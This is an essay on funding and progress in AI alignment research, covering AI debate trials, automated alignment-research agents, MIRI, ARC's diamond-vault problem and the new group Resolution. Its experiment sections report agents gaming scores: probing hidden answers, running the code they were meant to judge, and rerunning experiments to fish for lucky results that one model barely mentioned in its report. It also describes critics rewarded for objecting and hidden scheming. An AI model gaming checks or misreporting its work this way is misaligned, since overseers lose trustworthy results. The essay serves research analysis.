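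Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges, using little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI expert argue for one answer did not help. Groups using weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the judges were still far from reliable.

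AI judges mostly did not become more accurate with debate. In one version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This may not contradict the results of Elasky and colleagues. Carro's AI judges already knew most of the answers in that version, so debate had less room to help. One debater also always had to defend a false answer, whereas Elasky's critics could agree with a correct one.

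### What compute can improve

OpenAI had a budget and a deadline for Superalignment, but it said in its announcement that the work needed breakthroughs, so the project fails the plan test. The output test is inconclusive, because the team never received the promised compute and nobody has published its actual budget.

More compute clearly improves some results. On language questions, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, although in chess it fell as the student grew. More capable judges also tend to judge debates better. Money could pay for longer debate training and better trials with people. Each of Carro's participants judged only one debate, and a funder could hire judges for months and train them to spot bad arguments.

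But most of these measurements come from tasks with known answers. Developers need scalable oversight for tasks without known answers, and nobody has shown that the same trends hold for those. Kenton and colleagues consider this the most important open question about their result. They suspect a judge would find it harder to tell good reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning in subjects less exact than mathematics.

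Progress on debate seems to have been limited by ideas. It came from a new protocol, which took a few theorists' time, and from a corrected definition. Larger models did not remove the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano had described. Researchers still need a way to judge correct but unstable arguments, and a way to stop critics from fooling the judge without restricting what the critics can explain. They also need a theory of when a student model will follow its supervisor's intentions instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

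Theorists have a form of ground truth because other mathematicians can check their proofs, as the correction of the 2025 theorem shows. The theorem guarantees that a good strategy exists for an honest debater, but not that training will find it. DeepMind instructed its critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but the critic learned to object to nearly everything because objecting earned it rewards.

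## AI systems that do alignment research

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got to test its plan for an automated researcher. But AI agents now do several kinds of research, and other groups have measured how well they do it. The clearest results come from mathematics, where a computer can check answers.

### Two proofs in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which theorists had been trying to settle since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast program can do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A problem that needs a new construction is a fair example of an idea-limited problem,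 and in this case an AI system supplied the idea.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

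Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months, yet the organisations behind the Lean proof checker and its library endorsed it the next day. Lean can check such a long proof because a small program, called a kernel, verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to find the argument convincing or even understand it.

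People still have to check a few things around the proof. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026) describes four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed eight days before the announcement.

- Does the code state the right theorem? Lean will happily accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, as Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, also warns. Alpöge used a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Lean's shared library, where number theorists had examined it.
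- Does all the code compile? Dozens of people ran it, using about 100 gigabytes of memory each.
- Has anyone slipped in an extra axiom or altered a definition? Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof was of the same statement.
- Could Lean itself have a bug? Several kernels that other people had written accepted the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

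### What a reliable check does for a budget

If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, 20,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one, and the proof checker can discard the failures with little computation. The lack of an idea used to be a good reason to doubt that money would help. For a clearly stated problem with ground truth, it now means only that the cost of the search is unknown.

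Suppose the proof checker were replaced with a human judge who accepts every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 20,000 attempts, the judge would accept about two correct answers and 200 wrong ones. The right idea would probably be among them, but nobody could use it without a way to tell it from the wrong ones. A bigger budget would produce more of both in the same proportion.

Even with a perfect way to check solutions, each attempt may have no chance of success, and a list of famous successes doesn't show how many searches failed. By 新智元's count, four of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November, including P versus NP.

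Proving that an AI system is aligned would also require a formal definition of alignment for a real system, and none is generally accepted. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had an agreed statement for 167 years before it had a proof.

### Agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Researchers can score progress on some alignment problems. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels, and they can grade any method against correct answers kept hidden during training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. In OpenAI's original study, simple training had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models on this task.

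Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, each in its own isolated environment, sharing findings on a forum and sending predictions to a separate server for scoring. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' methods compared the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. If the weak model had given mostly the same label to similar examples, that label was probably reliable. The method trained the strong model on the half of the examples whose labels seemed most reliable, and recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as alien, though they could follow it. They say they spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing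 them.

The methods had mixed results elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method at that scale and scored it in a simple way, so this result is weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve.

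The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent ignored the weak model and used the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but a hidden test set is much easier to exploit than a proof checker.

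Agents that started from different, deliberately vague suggestions did much better than agents without them, which soon converged on a few similar ideas. Even the agents without suggestions recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. If so, research would be limited by a shortage of experiments that people can trust rather than a shortage of ideas.

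### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a problem closer to the everyday work of AI companies. They picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, reward hacking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the others' results, wrote a short paper describing a new method before seeing any score, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

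For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent gained nothing by fixing only the easy cases. The evaluation disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

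The agents improved all ten scores. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents needed several benchmarks because methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed.

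The prices are more useful to a funder than the ranking. At Chen and colleagues' rates, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, plus the chips for training. The agents did better largely because they could make many failed attempts. In a comparison of 30 runs with a researcher's idea and 30 without, starting from the idea did not help.

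In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit of the same ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. This is the closest anyone has come to the situation that matters most, in which a weaker system has to align its successor. However, the audit covered only known failures, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training.

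A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. The cheating was mostly agents resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People are also more productive on well-defined tasks when they use newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

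### Judgement and invention

In all these experiments, people had chosen the question and how to score the results. Agents do much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, while other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. The margin of error was about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%. It did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Sarah Wang's rerun in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found no progress in newer models.

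Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar ratings. The researchers therefore agreed fairly well on the easy cases and hardly at all on the rest, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt that the field can recognise good work in advance. By one outside estimate, they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and longer study might have increased their agreement. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

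In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

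This task had a clear score, so a clear score is evidently not enough on its own. Wen's and Chen's agents could combine and adjust known techniques in short experiments until something worked, but matching the published method here required a better idea than the literature then contained. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of its result, so carrying out a good idea was also a problem.

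In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one about how to control the personas that language models adopt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

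The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of hours of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny or artificial data sets, gave up on them within ten hours and made no major changes of direction after that. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

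Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. Both stopped even though they knew how much remained, contrary to the assumption in most arguments about money and ideas that a researcher with a larger budget would at least try more things. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same faults. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. But neither rejection was close, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews. Both research groups plan to repeat their tests, and stronger models have come out since.

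### Carlsmith's division

Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Empirical research produces claims that an experiment or a formal proof can test, such as whether a training method makes a model more honest. Conceptual research produces claims that neither can do much to test, such as whether a list of possible dangers is complete, or whether good behaviour in weak systems is a sound reason to trust a much stronger one.

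The division between empirical and conceptual research depends on whether claims can be tested, not on how deep the thinking is. Carlsmith would count Einstein's theory of relativity as empirical, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because astronomers could test its predictions. Conceptual alignment research is closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future. In geology, the evidence for continental drift eventually persuaded the sceptics, but people can go on defending a bad philosophical argument for centuries. To train an AI system for conceptual work, developers need people to judge which of its answers are good, and the experts disagree.

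Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the empirical part of alignment research. Companies want AI that does good biology and physics, so they have a strong incentive to solve the evaluation problems that alignment shares with those sciences. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without a major conceptual advance that can't be tested. That system could then help with the conceptual work. He still thinks it quite possible that research into making AI more powerful is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he wants society to be able to slow it down.

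One critic replied that empirical science depends on conceptual judgement at every stage. For example, two laboratories might measure how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal, and one might get 1 millisecond and the other 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, and somebody would have to realize that one laboratory had measured something else. Carlsmith answered that people can test such an explanation once an AI system has proposed it. But the critic was more worried about what the system fails to propose. A reader can check a flaw that the system names in a paper, but no experiment will confirm its report that nothing is missing.

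### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for releasing a dangerous model, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the next one and estimates the probability that it is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low, developers release the new model, and it joins the research on its successor.

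Such an estimate depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a safe, weak model shows about a dangerous, strong one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

Shared mistakes can greatly increase the chance that every study misses a danger. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the model if the assumption is false, that chance is at least 10%. A developer who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 10,000,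 even though each study was sound on its own terms.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no person would make. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so their opinions are not independent. AI systems may also produce more work than people can read. In most sciences, later failures expose earlier errors, but in alignment research the failure might be the release of a misaligned system.

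The experiments partly answer this. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures for this reason, and their agents had to commit to a written method before seeing a score, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Kirgis and colleagues' automated reviewers found many of the faults that experts found, so criticism may be easier to automate than research. But the reviewers rejected almost every draft, and both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

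Anthropic's more ambitious reply is that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents for fuzzy tasks, with human judgement as the weak supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this kind of generalisation is one of the two main hopes, along with scalable oversight, but they object that nobody can measure whether it worked on a task that nobody can grade. Existing debate protocols also have a gap here, since they break an argument into parts but do not handle parts whose errors are connected.

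The critique suggests practising on substitutes, such as questions that an expert can grade but a novice can't, or finished research projects that a model has not seen. Both would mainly take money, and the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues already use the second kind. Irving, who helped write the critique, is now at Resolution, which plans to automate alignment theory, so he evidently doesn't see the obstacles as a reason to stop trying.

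### What compute can now buy

| Subproblem | Available check | Effect of automation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about debate and similar protocols | Proof checker | Compute can find proofs; people must still choose realistic assumptions |
| Training away known kinds of misbehaviour | Several benchmarks, some of them hidden | Mostly money-limited in small models, with one promising trial on a large one |
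| Weak-to-strong training | Hidden correct answers | Money-limited where answers exist; unproven where they do not |
| Detecting hidden goals | Flaws that researchers planted | Compute can improve detection of planted flaws, which may differ from natural ones |
| Choosing research directions | Experts' opinions, which often conflict | Still limited by ideas and skilled people |
| Judging whether all the evidence makes a model safe to release | None that specialists trust | Still idea-limited |

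The most valuable new idea for a funder may therefore be a new way to test the agents' results. Before somebody thought of letting a weak model stand in for human supervisors, no budget could have bought 800 hours of automated work on the problem, because the agents would have had no way to measure their progress. People still design most of these tests, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that when agents begin to design their own, a flaw in one test will affect all the research that relies on it.

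Checks also differ in how long they take. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them will take days to test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than general ability, which is easier to get feedback on.

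## Alignment theory: MIRI, the latent knowledge prize and Resolution

AI agents can quickly improve an alignment method when a benchmark scores the result, but a benchmark covers only situations someone has set up. Alignment theorists look for principled reasons to expect a model to behave well in other situations, ideally before its developer trains it. Donors have funded this work through a small permanent team, a prize contest and, in 2026, a large new organisation.

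### MIRI's two decades of research

MIRI dates its alignment work to about 2003, when Yudkowsky stopped believing that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. It later spent several years building a community of people interested in the subject. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoners.

One question was how to estimate the result of a computation when there isn't time to run it. An AI system that designs its successor needs to do this, and so do people deciding whether to switch the successor on. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so is never unsure about, for example, a distant digit of π.

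MIRI's best-known answer, from 2016, is logical induction, which treats the probability of a mathematical claim as its price in a market. A share pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose shares in claims such as "this distant digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 12 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share in each claim pays out 10 cents a share on average and keeps 2 cents. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. So it must lower this price towards 10 cents, even if it has no time to compute the digits.

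MIRI's researchers proved that a logical induction algorithm exists and that it eventually learns any pattern a fast trader could exploit. This made it clearer what good reasoning with limited time would mean. But the proof gives no useful limit on how long the learning takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for developers to use.

Funders supported this research despite doubts about it. The Future of Life Institute awarded a MIRI researcher $250,000 in 2015. Open Philanthropy thought the MIRI papers it had reviewed amounted to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor, but it still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had praised logical induction. It added about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI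 $15.6 million in cryptocurrency.

By then MIRI had tried something more practical. In 2017 it began looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the method companies use to train neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights. It hoped the resulting systems would be easier to understand and align. Donors helped MIRI double its research team to about 20 people in two years.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also been too slow, given how soon Soares and Yudkowsky expected very powerful AI.

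Money was evidently not the main obstacle. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and expected to spend just over $7.4 million. It held no winter fundraiser, and a summary of the update read, "Our funding situation is good."

Critics had long objected that MIRI's idealised reasoners had too little in common with the neural networks that companies were building. If they were right, more staff would only have taken the research further in the wrong direction. MIRI also kept most of its newer work private, partly because it feared helping others build dangerous AI, so outsiders could not find mistakes in it the way rival laboratories had with the supposed cancer viruses.

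MIRI's public work that year included infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. Hubinger and Shlegeris, who later became influential elsewhere, both worked at MIRI in 2020.

In January 2024 MIRI announced it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers the following year. One reader of the announcement welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical skills could do such different work. A permanent team gives researchers years to think, but if they conclude that the original plan has failed, they may have the wrong skills for the next one.

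### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, asked the public how to get a model to reveal what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. ARC calls this eliciting latent knowledge.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes ARC's main example, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other defences. People watch the vault through cameras, which a robber or the system could tamper with. The system needs a detailed model of the vault to choose its actions, so that model may represent a theft even when the video still shows the diamond.

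Suppose the developers train a reporter, a program that reads the system's internal computations and answers questions about the vault. They want a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, but they may get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

| What happened | What the cameras show | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
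|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary theft | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft with a faked video | The diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can grade the answers in the first two cases, where both reporters get full marks. They cannot reliably grade the answers in the third, because they would make the same mistake as the human simulator. ARC also assumes that the human simulator may be simpler and faster than the other reporter, in which case training would favour it.

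ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited people to propose a training method that would always produce the direct translator. ARC could give a counterexample to every method its own staff had thought of. It offered prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had already published, so entrants could win without solving the problem if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat their idea.

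In the first round, eight people shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of February 2022 ARC had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal solved the problem.

Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. A person watching the video notices a screen that takes a second to go up, but if the robber repeats the theft with faster and faster screens, one eventually goes up between two frames. The world has barely changed since the previous attempt, yet the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise a reporter for such jumps.

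ARC replied that the system might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the system's memory but reverses the sentence's meaning. The direct translator, which reports honestly, would then have to change its answer abruptly and would incur the penalty.

Another group of entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that helped a second AI system with a task, since true information should be more useful than a human's mistaken beliefs. But the reporter could give false answers and still pass useful information to the second system through its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by restricting how the reporter could phrase its answers. ARC then described a reporter that hides the information in facts that people can't check.

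The contest cost about as much as MIRI spent in two weeks of 2020. ARC was surprised by how many good entries it received and learned several new tricks and counterexamples, but its staff had already considered most of the approaches. About 90% of the submissions fell into a few families. Many people working separately had reached the same ideas, which is some evidence that new ones were scarce. The evidence would be stronger if the entrants had worked on the problem for years instead of weeks.

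ARC could judge so many entries quickly because one counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. Failing to find one didn't prove that a proposal worked, since somebody might find a counterexample later. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and it acknowledged that its counterexamples might never arise in practice, so a method it rejected could still work on real models.

### ARC's measurable target

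After the contest, ARC continued the work with a small team, which later included Jacob Hilton, one of the prizewinners. In late 2022 it published a paper on the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC described this as central to its approach to latent knowledge.

The work became more concrete in 2025, when ARC adopted the goal of predicting a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could help with alignment. A developer can estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by running it on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, the developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one.

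Now suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The developer can estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply the results. About three million runs are enough, provided that something in the network's structure shows that the events are independent.

ARC wants an algorithm that finds and uses such structure, even if the explanation is as long as the network and no person can understand it. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation short enough for an algorithm to match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it always does, but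 a mechanistic algorithm would conclude this only if it found a reason in the network's structure. This matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every tested input.

In May 2026 ARC achieved its goal for one simple kind of untrained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the averages, spreads and correlations change from layer to layer, without ever running the network. For a network with *n* neurons in each layer and a permitted error of *ε*, the work grows as *n*²/*ε*² for sampling but only as *n*/*ε*² for ARC's algorithm. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not tried to make the code efficient.

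ARC had introduced the basic method in 2022, but it found the details that made the method accurate enough only after it set out to beat sampling. Choosing something to measure was therefore an advance in itself, and outsiders could now check the results by running the code.

But an untrained network has learned nothing, so it contains no hidden knowledge. During training, a network develops structure that ARC's algorithm does not account for. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, handling each change during training, to be much harder.

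In June an ARC researcher, giving a personal view, said that academics could work on many kinds of network in parallel, so money can speed up that part of the programme. But ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe learned structure and use the description in an estimate. The researcher thought that good small examples would be a "huge win" and continued failure to find them a "huge red flag". Nobody at ARC seemed able to state precisely how to detect that a model had given a good answer for the wrong reasons, though some staff remained optimistic.

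ARC has run a second contest that is judged very differently. Entrants write programs to estimate the outputs of random networks, and a computer scores their accuracy within a fixed limit on arithmetic. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the prizes at more than $150,000. The networks in that round had 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up. The added depth is a useful test because, as AIcrowd notes, ARC's published methods break down in deeper networks.

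### Resolution's $160 million

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving and others started Resolution, originally called Sequent. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The other founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research group. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

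Coefficient Giving calls its $160 million for Resolution its largest AI safety grant. The sum is about 22 times what MIRI spent in 2020. Resolution will get $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much compute it needs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. The money will pay for AI models that help with research and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

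Resolution plans to pursue several approaches at once, "all of which could fail". It does not know of any single approach that is very likely to work. Five independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. These numbers are illustrative, and real approaches may share an assumption that turns out to be false. But partial successes may be useful in combination, which is Resolution's main reason for putting the approaches in one organisation. Groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few exchanges if superintelligence arrived within a few years.

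Debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, is one of its approaches. Singular learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, is another. It studies which of many possible solutions a learning system will adopt. Different settings of a neural network's weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, and some solutions allow many more such settings than others. For an idealised learner, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that each solution has a cost of roughly

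*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* the average error and *λ* a measure of the solution's complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lowest cost.

Suppose that solution A makes slightly larger errors than solution B, by 0.01 on average, but has a *λ* of 10 while B's is 50. With 10,000 examples, A's larger errors add 100 to its total and B's greater complexity adds 368 to B's, so A has the lower total and the learner favours it. With 100,000 examples, the additions are 1,000 for A and 460 for B, so the learner favours B. A developer who tested the model early in training would therefore have tested a different solution from the one in the finished model. Companies do not train models exactly as the formula assumes, so it is only a rough guide to what may happen.

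Resolution sees singular learning theory and debate as complementary. The theory might show developers when they can most easily influence what a model learns, but not what it should learn. Debate could help people judge which behaviour to reward. Developers might also use the theory to predict whether training will lead models to debate honestly.

### What an asymptotic guarantee would prove

Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees for alignment. Such a guarantee means that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if the developer uses enough data, training time or some other resource, though the guarantee need not specify how much is enough.

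Suppose a theorem shows that the chance of unsafe behaviour after *N* training examples is at most *C*/√*N*, for some constant *C*. If *C* is 10, a hundred million examples bring the limit down to one in a thousand. If *C* is a million, reaching the same limit takes 10¹⁸ examples. The theorem is true in both cases, but it would help a developer only in the first. Logical induction has the same weakness, since it guarantees good estimates only eventually.

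The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Theorists have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution is not trying to fill that gap. It plans to assume certain things about how training works, prove a guarantee from them, and then change real training to fit the assumptions as closely as possible. A developer would still need experiments to find out how closely training fit them. The theorem would also cover only what Resolution had defined as unsafe.

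Even so, a guarantee of this kind could be worth having, because developers would learn from it which conditions to measure and what could go wrong if those conditions failed. Testing a finished model can reveal faults, but it is much less useful for predicting when a method that works today will stop working.

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, though its researchers are not confident that automation will work in time. They think proofs and experiments together will catch more false progress than either would alone.

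Resolution could also harm smaller organisations. Few experienced researchers are available to lead new groups, and Resolution wants to hire some of them. It does not plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, although it thinks the field needs their ideas. It intends to offset this by giving some of its money to other groups and sharing its tools with them.

### The $143,000 that started Timaeus

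Part of Resolution grew from much smaller grants. In August 2023 four people, including Hubinger, gave Timaeus its first $143,000 through Manifund's regranting programme. In this programme, part-time grantmakers called regrantors each decide how to spend a sum from other donors.

Manifund estimates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole programme had given away. The calculation values Timaeus by the size of Resolution's later grant, so it measures a funder's expectations rather than progress in alignment. Manifund was also raising money when it published the figure, and it chose its best example. But the grant did help a little-known approach survive until a large funder could judge it on several years of work.

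### Bringing in mathematicians and economists

Before founding Resolution, Irving's team at AISI ran the Alignment Project, which funds researchers outside AISI. It began with a little over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that governments, companies and charities have since increased this to £27 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

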